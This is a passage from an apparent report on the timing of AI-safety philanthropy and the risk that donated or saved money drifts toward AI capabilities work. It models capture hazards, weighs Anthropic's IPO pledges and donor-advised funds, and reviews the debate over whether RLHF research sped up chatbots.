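| 3% | $89 million | $122 million |
| 6% | $33 million | $90 million |

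If the harm ratio k has fallen from 1 to almost 0 and the hazard has stayed at 3%, waiting has gone from a bad plan to a good one. But if the hazard has doubled to 6%, waiting is as bad a plan as before. The fall in k can't offset more than a doubling, because it only reduces 1 + k from 2 to 1. If k was really 0.07 in OpenAI's first years, its fall has helped very little, and a rise in the hazard from 3% to 3.3% would outweigh it.

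Further growth in AI spending can hardly reduce the loss from capture, since k for cash is already close to zero. The donor still loses the safety work her money would have paid for, so waiting is still a mistake if the hazard exceeds her return.

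## What changes when the savings are shares in AI companies?

The donor in the earlier examples held ordinary investments, so her return was unrelated to the risk of capture. But much of the money that may go to AI safety is currently in shares of frontier AI companies. When such a company does well, its shareholders have more to give, and they may also change their minds about what to fund.

### The Anthropic listing

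Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* values the company at around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion shares worth $141 billion, and 80% of that is $113 billion, which roughly matches the AP's figure.

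Anthropic's filing reportedly describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. They also can't give away most of the shares yet. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they generally have to keep their shares until the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027 or until a year after the prospectus, whichever comes first. From about spring 2027 they may transfer up to 29% of their shares, worth about $41 billion, which is a little over a third of what they have pledged.

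Employees have made pledges too, and Anthropic matches them with shares. About half the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees, and one for each given by newer employees. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could reach $53 billion. The $53 billion figure fits a share price of about $95, but at the offer price, the 550 million shares that Anthropic has reserved would be worth about $46 billion.

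Some of this giving has already happened. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports, citing the prospectus, that Anthropic booked a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees donated in August 2026. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Mint reports that after two early opportunities to sell, they must also fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, in many cases by 60 days.

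The company has also set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund to hold 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half. Sultan and Shah reported in October, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, that stockholders still had to approve the plan. UA.News later described the fund as having received the shares.

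The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a foundation. The law professor Steven Dean told Marketplace (*Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?*, 2026) that it therefore doesn't have to give anything away, and that Anthropic could take all the money back. Anthropic has promised more details about how it will govern the fund. Until it provides them, a safety group should probably think of the $70 billion as Anthropic's own money.

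### Other large stakes

The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% would have been worth some $220 billion at OpenAI's valuation of roughly $850 billion in early 2026. The Foundation has committed $25 billion, equal to about 11% of that value, to diseases and "AI resilience".

Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna moved their early stake in Anthropic into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to a spokesperson cited by KSL. Unlike the founders' pledge, this transfer has already happened.

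OpenAI's employees also hold valuable shares, but the company decides when they can donate them. In November 2025 it let current and former staff give vested shares to charity, about 18 months later than planned, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). They had only a short time to decide how much to give.

| Pool | Rough value | Who could still change its use |
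|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the match | $76 billion | Each employee, until the shares are donated |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $220 billion | The Foundation's board |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake in Anthropic | Not public | The nonprofit that now holds it |

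### How much of this is for AI safety?

Nobody has published a breakdown of the pledges by cause, and most pledges don't seem to name a cause. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. But effective altruists also care about global poverty and animals. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes charities for neglected causes preparing for a windfall. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one Anthropic founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

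Even a small share of the three Anthropic pools in the table would greatly increase AI-safety funding. The pools total about $258 billion, and 1% of that is about 18 times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety grants in 2025.

The breakdown also affects how much money could be captured. If a founder meant to spend his shares on malaria nets and then keeps them, the loss falls on malaria charities rather than AI safety. The $258 billion is therefore a poor measure of the savings at risk of capture. Only money set aside for safety counts, and most of these people may not have set any aside yet, because they haven't decided what to fund.

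### Donor-advised funds

Many employees will probably put their shares in a donor-advised fund, since Anthropic works with firms that run them. A donor can't take the shares back, because they then belong to the charity that runs the fund. She can only recommend grants, though the charity nearly always follows her recommendations. She can't invest the money in a friend's AI company for her own profit, but she can still choose a cause other than AI safety.

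Putting the shares in a donor-advised fund blocks some routes to capture but not others. Musk sent some of his gifts to OpenAI through donor-advised funds, so money in such an account can reach an organization that builds AI. The account might also keep its AI shares for years, if the charity that runs it allows that.

A private foundation has to pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, but a donor-advised fund does not. American donor-advised funds now hold more than $300 billion. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, say that only about a quarter of this leaves in a typical year, and that much of that goes to other donor-advised funds. They blame the incentives, because donors have already taken their tax deduction and the firms that run the accounts usually earn fees on the money that stays in them.

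Even if accounts pay out an average of 25% a year, much of the money can remain unspent for years, because some accounts may never pay anything. If every account paid out 25% of its balance each year, less than 6% of the money would be left after ten years. But if half the money were in accounts that paid out 50% a year and the other half in accounts that paid nothing, the first-year average would also be 25%, and half the original money would still be there after ten years.

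Allardice and Goldberg aren't neutral, because one runs a charity that wants donations and the other runs an organization that advises donors. Adam Nash expects the AI generation to give more quickly than earlier donors, but he has an interest too, since he runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy. Donors with good intentions can also be slow to give because choosing grants is hard, especially in a field where few people can evaluate them.

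### Does holding the shares pay for capabilities work?

The effect depends mainly on who sold the shares. In Anthropic's offering, the company sold 956.35 million new shares and existing holders sold 23.65 million. At $83 a share, about $79 billion went to Anthropic, before fees, and about $2 billion to the holders. So nearly 98 cents of every dollar a safety fund spent in the offering went to Anthropic, a frontier company that could spend it on chips.

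The fund got shares in return, which it can sell later to fund grants. Its purchase also probably didn't change how much Anthropic raised. Mint reports that investors wanted several times as many shares as were available, so someone else would have bought the fund's portion. The same purchase could have mattered much more in 2021, when Anthropic was small and had fewer willing investors.

Someone who buys an Anthropic share on the stock market pays its previous owner, not the company. An employee who keeps shares she received as pay doesn't give the company any cash either. But demand for the shares helps the company indirectly by supporting their price, since a high price makes it easier to raise money. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that heavy sales by insiders could make it harder for the company to sell new shares.

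One donor selling her shares would barely reduce how much the company can raise. Assuming, as a guess, that selling $1 of shares lowers the company's market value by $1, the share price would fall by about 0.007% if the $100 million donor sold everything. If Anthropic then held another $79 billion offering, it would raise about $5 million less. That is 5 cents for each dollar she sold, and by the earlier estimate a dollar added to today's capabilities budgets does very little extra harm. If all the founders and employees sold together, the effect could be large, but the limits on sales exist partly to prevent that.

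The company's match moves money the other way. Anthropic pays it in Class N stock, which has almost no voting rights. These shares generally turn into ordinary ones when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. So when a charity sells its matched shares, stock market investors pay for its work, and Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost by owning a slightly smaller part of the company. It is less clear how the Public Benefit Fund will raise cash. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, a Swedish report from before the listing, noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how the fund would convert its shares.

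Wanting to influence the company is a weak reason here for a donor to keep her shares, because the founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters.

### Mission hedging

A better reason to hold AI shares is mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value if the problem one wants to solve gets worse. If AI advances quickly, its dangers will be more urgent and Anthropic's shares will probably be worth more, so a donor who owns them will have more to give when the need is greater.

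Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely. The donor's $100 million of AI shares would be worth $150 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow, while ordinary investments would stay at $100 million either way. Both average $100 million. But if a dollar spent on safety does twice as much good when progress is fast, the AI shares would do about 17% more good on average.

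That assumes other safety donors' wealth doesn't depend on AI. Suppose they hold AI shares too, so that the field's whole budget rises by half when progress is fast and falls by half when it is slow. Suppose also, as in the estimate of the harm ratio, that a safety dollar does proportionally less good the more the field already spends. Safety money is then scarcest when progress is slow, because nearly everyone's shares have fallen. In the table, one unit is the good a safety dollar does when progress is slow and the field's budget is normal.

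| What other safety donors hold | Average good from her AI shares | Average good from her ordinary investments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investments | 175 million | 150 million |
| AI shares | 150 million | 167 million |

AI safety may already be close to the bottom row. Moskovitz and Tuna's money made up more than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety in early 2025. Much of their fortune came from Facebook, but the field's next large donors will mostly be people who own shares in Anthropic. Holding AI shares as a hedge would make sense for a field with no money in AI, but a new donor to AI safety who has cash can probably do more good by keeping it out of AI shares.

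The hedge can also fail when it is most needed. Anthropic warned investors of a possible "catastrophic AI-related incident" whose damages could be too large to insure. After such an incident, governments and the public would urgently want safety research, but the shares could be nearly worthless. Mission hedging works well when the danger grows as the companies prosper, but badly when a disaster ruins one of them. Something similar happened to charities after FTX's founder promised large sums for AI safety. People left their jobs to start new groups, and within months the money was gone.

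### Will the money favor the company?

A donor who holds shares in a frontier company may avoid grants that would slow it down, even if she wants nothing for herself. Suppose a campaign group asks Anthropic's founders to support a law that would lower the company's value by 1%. Their pledged shares would lose about $1.1 billion, eight times Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025. A founder who meant to give all that money to safety could sincerely decide that the law would do more harm than good. He might be right, but the same reasoning would count against almost any proposal that hurt the company.

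Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit doesn't fully solve this problem. They no longer profit from the stake, but the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well. Only selling the shares would remove that financial interest.

Some people in AI safety expect the donors of the new money to follow Anthropic's view of the problem. They think these donors will assume that enough talent and money can make very powerful AI safe, and that working on the most capable models is the best way to learn how. The grants would go mostly to technical research inside or alongside AI companies, and little to campaigns for a pause, international treaties or public protest. Researchers who depended on this money might also be reluctant to criticize the companies. One critic, who thinks Anthropic is as reckless as its rivals, expects people with his views to be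 squeezed out of the field.

Critics can point to Anthropic's prospectus, which described the company's culture as one where "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A donor who believes this could pay for capabilities work and sincerely call it safety spending. TechCrunch's estimate also implies that longer-serving employees pledged about two-thirds of the shares that staff pledged, because the company's match is worth about 2.3 times what employees promised. They have had the most time to absorb the company's views, although some may have joined because they already held them.

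The rules on charitable money add to the tilt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving. This keeps the fund from lobbying for Anthropic, but also from supporting a campaign to regulate the company. American private foundations can't fund political campaigns either, and the law tightly limits their support for lobbying.

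Anthropic answers the charge by pointing to the policies it supports. It gave money to a political group that favors transparency rules for frontier companies and opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes stronger protections. Anthropic said such rules would mean "*more* scrutiny of companies like ours". This is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply favor whatever helps it. But the group's priorities don't include a halt to training more powerful models, which is what the harshest critics want.

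Defenders can also say the donors won't all think alike. Many will give to animals or to poor families, and Anthropic's share price will hardly affect which of those grants they choose. Those who sell their shares will have less reason to protect the company, and individuals can spend their own money on political work that large foundations have to avoid. The field now depends so heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna that thousands of new donors might broaden it even if most admired Anthropic.

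There is little evidence yet to test either prediction, because most of the shares can't be transferred before spring 2027. The critics' prediction seems likely to be partly right, because people generally fund work they believe in, and many of these donors chose to work at Anthropic. But funding technical research instead of protest is capture only if the research mainly helps a company build or sell more powerful models. Even without capture, this bias may mean that a safety dollar given later does less good than one given now, which is a disadvantage of waiting for these donors.

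### When the price and the hazard rise together

So far, holding Anthropic shares has been very profitable. Dario Amodei and others sold some in April 2026 at $25.91 each, and by November the price was more than three times that. A safety donor who sold $100 million of shares in April would have missed a gain of about $220 million. A capture hazard of 5% or even 10% a year looks trivial compared with that return.

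The same rise makes a pledge harder to keep. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, so a pledge of shares made then costs about 15 times as much to honor at the offer price. Shareholders whose company has done that well may also become more confident that building AI is the best way to make it safe. If so, the hazard is highest when the shares are worth the most, and a calculation that uses the average return and average hazard overstates the value of waiting.

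Suppose the $100 million donor holds Anthropic shares and plans to give them to safety in three years. The shares are equally likely to triple in a boom or lose half their value in a slump. Each year, the chance that she decides the money would do more good in new AI companies is 20% in the boom and 2% in the slump. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that k is close to zero, so captured money is effectively lost to safety.

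| | Value of the shares after three years | Chance they still go to safety | Average left for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | $300 million | 51% | $154 million |
| Slump | $50 million | 94% | $47 million |
| Average of the two | $175 million | 73% | $100 million |

After three years she would have about $100 million for safety, the same as if she had given the shares away at once. Waiting gains nothing because she is most likely to change her mind when the shares are worth most. If she used only the average return of about 20% a year and the average hazard of 11%, she would expect to have $123 million and would decide to wait.

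She would do better to make a binding commitment before the price moves. Anthropic's employees already have to schedule many of their sales in advance to prevent insider trading, and a donor could similarly instruct a trustee to sell at set prices and pass the cash to named safety groups. If that cut the yearly hazard during the boom from 20% to 5%, the average left for safety would rise to about $152 million. A revocable pledge or a donor-advised fund alone wouldn't achieve this, because she could still change her mind after the boom.

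## Does early spending on safety-only institutions lower the risk or raise it?

If the $100 million donor gives the money now to a safety-only institution (one that works on AI safety and neither builds nor sells frontier models), she can't decide in year six that it would do more good in an AI company. But the institution's leaders can change their minds too, and its staff can leave. Early grants also produce methods and trained people that frontier companies may use, so a donor who spends early to avoid capture may cause some of it.

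### Watching the companies and offering another job

Independent groups might also help protect other donors' money by noticing when a foundation or nonprofit begins to shift toward capabilities work and saying so publicly.

Safety-only institutions did little to challenge AI companies while OpenAI was changing. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had opened in 2005, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had turned to technical research in 2013. Yet Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) reports that people worried about AI risk published very little criticism of AI companies before ChatGPT. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, recently found that he had downvoted one of the few such posts, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. His short list of people who did challenge the companies includes Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, but also Daniel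 Kokotajlo, who spoke out after working at OpenAI.

The case for independent groups as employers is better. In the comments on Ngo's essay, Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague argues that few people can refuse money and status for long, and that most come to believe the better-paid job is harmless or even helpful. He would rather change the incentives than ask for sacrifices. One way to change the incentives is to pay people to do safety research outside the companies.

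Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, partly agrees. He thinks it very unlikely that someone who wants to improve the world should work on speeding up a favorite AI company. The better options he names include safety teams inside the companies and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research. He also finds it plausible that some of the companies' safety researchers should leave for the independent groups. But METR and Redwood had only about 40 technical staff between them in 2025, so they could have hired only a few of those researchers.

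### Who pays the evaluators

METR tests powerful AI models before companies release them, and it has tried not to depend on any one donor. The group it grew out of received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR now gets money from the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual AI-safety network, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. But it still depends on the companies for access. No law requires them to let METR test unreleased models, so a company that disliked its findings could shut it out. The essay gives no example of this, but METR's staff must know it could happen.

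Redwood Research, which works on ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave, has relied much more on a single donor, Open Philanthropy, which has given it about $25 million. Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop doesn't prove that its donors left, because American nonprofits often record a grant covering several years in the year the donor promises it. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets had fallen to $6.5 million, enough for a little over two more years at that rate. That isn't much protection against a tempting offer from a frontier company.

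Financial ties haven't kept independent groups from criticizing the companies. SaferAI grades twelve AI companies on 65 safety criteria. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI has still lowered Anthropic's grade three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Anthropic consistently ranks first, however, which a suspicious reader might attribute to those ties.

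The field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, also has a tie to Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that the tie had affected any grants, but also no mechanism to prevent it from doing so.

So far, safety groups' ties to AI companies look more like a risk of capture than evidence that it has happened. The groups still spend their money on safety work, and some of that work embarrasses the companies. The questions they have decided not to ask are harder to identify.

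### How safety research helped to build chatbots

Ngo mainly describes how researchers who joined frontier companies to make AI safe helped make it powerful. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training pushes the first model toward answers the second scores highly. Christiano and Irving saw this as a first step toward supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. RLHF also helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions.

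Other projects at OpenAI had similar justifications. Dario Amodei argued for scaling up language models partly because safety research needed more capable ones. WebGPT, which could browse the internet, attracted safety researchers because a model that looks things up might be more honest. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

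DeepMind paid relatively little attention to language models until Irving moved there from OpenAI. In 2020 he helped start work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Ngo considers it important for DeepMind's later Gemini models. In its first paper, Anthropic described training a general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly", although the assistant was also a forerunner of its product, Claude.

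Ngo concludes that donors can no longer rely on the label "alignment research". He is confident only that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power, and he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Some of his evidence is his memory of private conversations. He also withdrew an accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on scaling, after commenters said that OpenAI had kept it unpublished for about six months.

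Marks accepts much of this history and says he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place. But he thinks Ngo has counted only the harms. Today's models mostly don't do the damage they could, and they reason in ordinary language that people can monitor. Marks gives safety work part of the credit for this. He also thinks that any progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell, because many of the faults that put customers off are alignment problems.

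Another commenter answers that companies will fix those faults anyway. If safety researchers fix them early, the companies move faster and the researchers have less time for problems that no customer notices. This suggests that a donor worried about capture should prefer research that companies have no commercial reason to do, though this research is also the hardest to judge.

### The dispute over human feedback

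In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his RLHF work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argued that more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need models that can learn from scarce and expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so someone had to show it worked. He also thought researchers would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it.

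He doubted that RLHF had sped up AI much. He said that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Anthropic was the only other company that had built its own RLHF system, and he didn't count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realized how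 good language models had become. He thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka and Christiano turned out to be closer on the size of the effect than they had seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that and guessed that the increase would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought the $10 billion did perhaps three to five times as much per dollar to speed up AI as average investment, because more of it went directly toward building AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

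Later evidence supported Habryka's view of how much RLHF mattered to the product. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that seems to have been trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Ngo adds that OpenAI's testers had preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a model more than 100 times its size. But that test probably overstated RLHF's benefit, because the small model had been trained to match the preferences of the same group of testers.

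It is harder to know how soon others would have done the same. Ngo points out that the most likely others were at DeepMind and Anthropic, where people who said they cared about safety also led the work. Each of them could truthfully say that someone else would have built a chatbot soon. A donor who funds the whole field can't use that excuse, because her money may support several of the people who each say the others would have done it.

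These guesses give a rough harm ratio. Suppose, as a guess, that RLHF took ten safety researchers three years, or 30 person-years. If powerful AI then arrives sooner, everyone else working on safety loses time. The field had about 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025.

| How much sooner powerful AI arrives | Person-years lost, with 400 people | Person-years lost, with 1,100 people |
|---|---|---|
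| 4 days | 4 | 12 |
| 2 weeks | 15 | 42 |
| 10 weeks | 77 | 212 |

The first column applies if safety work grows mainly because AI becomes impressive. In that case, an earlier ChatGPT release shortens the period before most people joined the field, which is roughly why Christiano thought a week's acceleration did little harm. If the field grows at its own pace, the lost weeks come at the end, when the field is large, and even 1,100 people may be too low an estimate of its size.

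Dividing by 30 gives a harm ratio of about 0.1 to 7. That range is too wide to settle whether RLHF was a mistake, especially since it leaves out any good that RLHF did. But even the low end is hundreds of times the ratio of 0.0002 for cash captured today. Early safety work that companies can use is therefore much more dangerous, per dollar, than savings they capture.

### What this means for groups outside the companies

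Most of the events in Ngo's history took place inside frontier companies, so it is strong evidence against funding safety research there. It is weaker evidence against funding METR or Redwood, which have no model of their own to improve, though outside groups can still supply the companies with ideas and people.

Publishing is the simplest way for ideas to spread, and some groups have limited what they publish. MIRI made its research private by default because it might help capabilities. Kulveit says that at a retreat in early 2023 his group discussed how language models performed worse because they had no space to think before answering. The group thought that giving them this space would be an easy way to improve them, so it wrote nothing about the idea and worked on other things. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has grown since 2026.

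Kulveit complains that groups get almost no credit for restraint, because nobody can see the paper they didn't write. Restraint may also achieve little. A researcher who had urged another group, EleutherAI, not to publicize a similar technique now doubts that this made a difference. Still, a donor who rewards only visible results will push her grantees toward work that companies can use.

Early funding also pays for training programs such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Suppose a fraction f of a program's graduates go into capabilities work and the rest stay in safety, and each one who leaves does k times as much harm as each one who stays does good. The program does more good than harm as long as f is below 1/(1 + k). That limit is one half if k is 1, one in six if k is 5, and one in 21 if k is 20. Graduates who would have done capabilities work anyway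 don't count against the program.

A list of graduates' employers wouldn't be enough to work out f, because someone on Anthropic's safety team may be making AI safer, making Claude more useful, or both. As a rough guide from the field as a whole, about 620 people worked on technical safety in 2025 at organizations known for it, and about 90 of them, or one in seven, were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. Even if all 90 jobs counted as capture, k would have to be about 6 for the harm to cancel the good done by the rest. But these figures leave out the people who matter most, those who have moved completely into capabilities work.

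Training people in a hurry can also waste their effort. One commenter on Ngo's essay thinks many junior researchers who followed Redwood into its specialty "kinda wasted their time". In the commenter's view, small grants and short training programs pushed them to start building things within days, when they might have done better to spend six weeks learning why Redwood had chosen the problem.

### Comparing institutions founded now and later

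Since institutions face a capture hazard of their own, the donor has to ask whether it is lower for those she could fund now or for those she could fund later. The comparison that follows is this report's own model. Suppose an institution can do ten years of useful work, equally valuable in each year, and faces a capture hazard of g per year. On average it delivers this share of its potential:

(1 − e^(−10g)) / (10g)

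At a 5% annual risk of capture, the expected share of ten years' work done before capture is 79%, and at 2% it is 91%. These shares are higher than the chances of lasting all ten years without capture (61% and 82%) because work done before capture still counts.

Suppose the donor can fund the institution today or save for five years first. With a 7% return and a 5% capture hazard on her savings, each dollar grows to an average of $1.11 after five years, assuming that captured money is lost but does no harm.

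| Yearly hazard if founded now | Yearly hazard if founded in five years | Value of spending now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 5% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 2% | 0.79 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows waiting is better by the same proportion, about 11%, which is just the growth of her savings. When both institutions face the same hazard, it cancels out, and the donor is back to comparing her return with the hazard on her savings. (The earlier rule, in which g counted against early grants, was for a donor who cares how many researchers are still working at some fixed later date. Here, a year of research is worth the same whenever it happens.)

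Spending now is better only in the third row, where the early institution is much safer. Its hazard has to be about two percentage points lower than a later institution's, because saving for five years gains her about 10% and each extra point of hazard reduces an institution's work by 4% to 5%. If later institutions face a 5% hazard, early ones must face less than about 2.9%.

The difference between institutions matters more if captured ones do harm. If a captured institution does as much harm each year as it used to do good, the third row becomes 0.81 for spending now and 0.63 for waiting, and the fourth becomes 0.57 for spending now and 0.90 for waiting.

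Few safety-only institutions have existed long enough to show which hazard is realistic. The Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI since 2013, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Redwood, the Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety have operated for a combined total of about 56 years, and none became a frontier company. The chance of that would be about 6% at a 5% annual hazard and 32% at a 2% annual hazard. But this is a hand-picked sample of well-known institutions, and the count ignores individual staff who left for companies.

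Safety institutions can also close or change focus without being captured by capabilities work. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and MIRI switched from technical research to communications and policy the same year. Both were losses to technical safety research, but neither helped a company build stronger models.

### Which are likely to be safer?

Safety-only institutions founded early have two advantages. Their founders often chose safety when it offered little money or prestige, and such people seem to drift less toward capabilities work. Early institutions can also find other donors before Anthropic's shareholders start giving on a large scale. A group founded in 2031 might depend on those shareholders from its first day, though an older group could come to depend on them too.

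Founders of later institutions could learn from OpenAI and from the RLHF dispute. They could write stricter charters and decide in advance what not to publish. By then, a law might give evaluators a right to test models, so they would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill. A donor who waits could also choose, instead of a new group, an existing one that has already turned down offers from frontier companies, provided other donors have kept it running in the meantime.

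Much of the risk of capture may depend on the calendar year rather than on when an institution was founded. An institution founded now would still be operating in the 2030s, so it would face any rise in hazard that a later one faces. If the hazard is 2% for every institution during the next five years and 5% after that, founding early and waiting deliver almost the same amount, 0.88 and 0.87. If the hazard is instead 5% at first and 2% afterwards, waiting delivers 1.00 and founding early delivers 0.81.

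None of these reasons supports a gap of two percentage points in favor of early institutions, so the donor should probably assume that the hazards are about equal. The kind of institution seems to matter more than its age. A group that tests models or studies problems with no commercial value gives a company less to take than a group that makes models more helpful. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, frontier companies released features similar to the tools that one founder of an independent safety project had built, and Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million.

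### Protecting the money still saved

An early institution might still be worth funding if it makes everyone else's savings safer. Suppose the donor spends $10 million of her $100 million on a group that watches foundations and helps donors write binding conditions, and that the group does no other good. To break even within five years, the group would have to cut the hazard on her remaining $90 million from 5% to about 2.9%, which is a lot to ask of one small group.

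The same group looks much more worthwhile if it protects many donors' money. If 1% of the money in Anthropic's three charitable pools were set aside for safety, the group would have about $2.6 billion to protect, and it would need to cut the hazard only from 5% to about 4.92% to be worth funding. Donors have good reason to fund this protection jointly, though no single donor has much reason to pay for it alone.

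OpenAI's restructuring gives some idea of what outside pressure can achieve. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won 20 concessions before they allowed it, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan. The campaign considers the most important concession to be that the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on questions of safety and security. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, recounts that the nonprofit also ended up with 26% of the company, up from the 10% to 20% first proposed. At the company's value then, the difference was worth $30 billion to $80 billion.

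Independent groups don't deserve all the credit for that, since the attorneys general had the power to block the deal and hired their own financial advisers. But if outside critics earned even 1% of the credit, their share would be $300 million to $800 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety grants in 2025. Most of that money may never go to AI safety, because the OpenAI Foundation also funds work on diseases. The case shows that outsiders have a better chance when someone with legal authority is listening, but nobody has comparable power over a private donor who revokes a pledge.

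Early institutions could also make savings less safe, because the people donors trust for advice may later work for the AI companies or help run them. After leaving OpenAI in 2021, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and later worked for the US government. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board. A former OpenAI researcher, replying to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), called the move sad and disappointing because, he said, working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself, to behave with less integrity.

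If Christiano persuades the board to spend more on safety and to restrain the company when necessary, early spending on safety research will have helped protect one of the world's largest charitable fortunes. If he changes little, his reputation may still reassure donors and officials who would otherwise have watched OpenAI more closely. He has been on the board for only about a month, so a donor has no reason yet to raise or lower her estimate of the risk because of him.

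## How much does this risk weigh against the other reasons to spend or save?

So far this report has mostly weighed the risk of capture against investment returns, but a donor to AI safety has other things to consider. Powerful AI may arrive before she has spent the money, other donors may give the field much more, nobody may be free to choose good grants this year, and AI systems may soon do safety research more cheaply than people can. If any of these considerations is strong enough, the risk of capture won't change her decision.

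### A model with a deadline

The most detailed published model of this choice seems to be the one that Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built for funders of AI safety. They imagine a single funder who controls all the field's money and wants to raise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year she spends some of it on research and some on influence over the people developing AI, and invests the rest. With their best guesses filled in, the three stocks change each year as follows:

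- Money (M) changes by r × M, minus what she spends.
- Research (R) changes by x^0.3 − 0.03 × R, where x is the year's spending on research.
- Influence (I) changes by c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I, where y is the year's spending on influence and c is how much influence a dollar buys.

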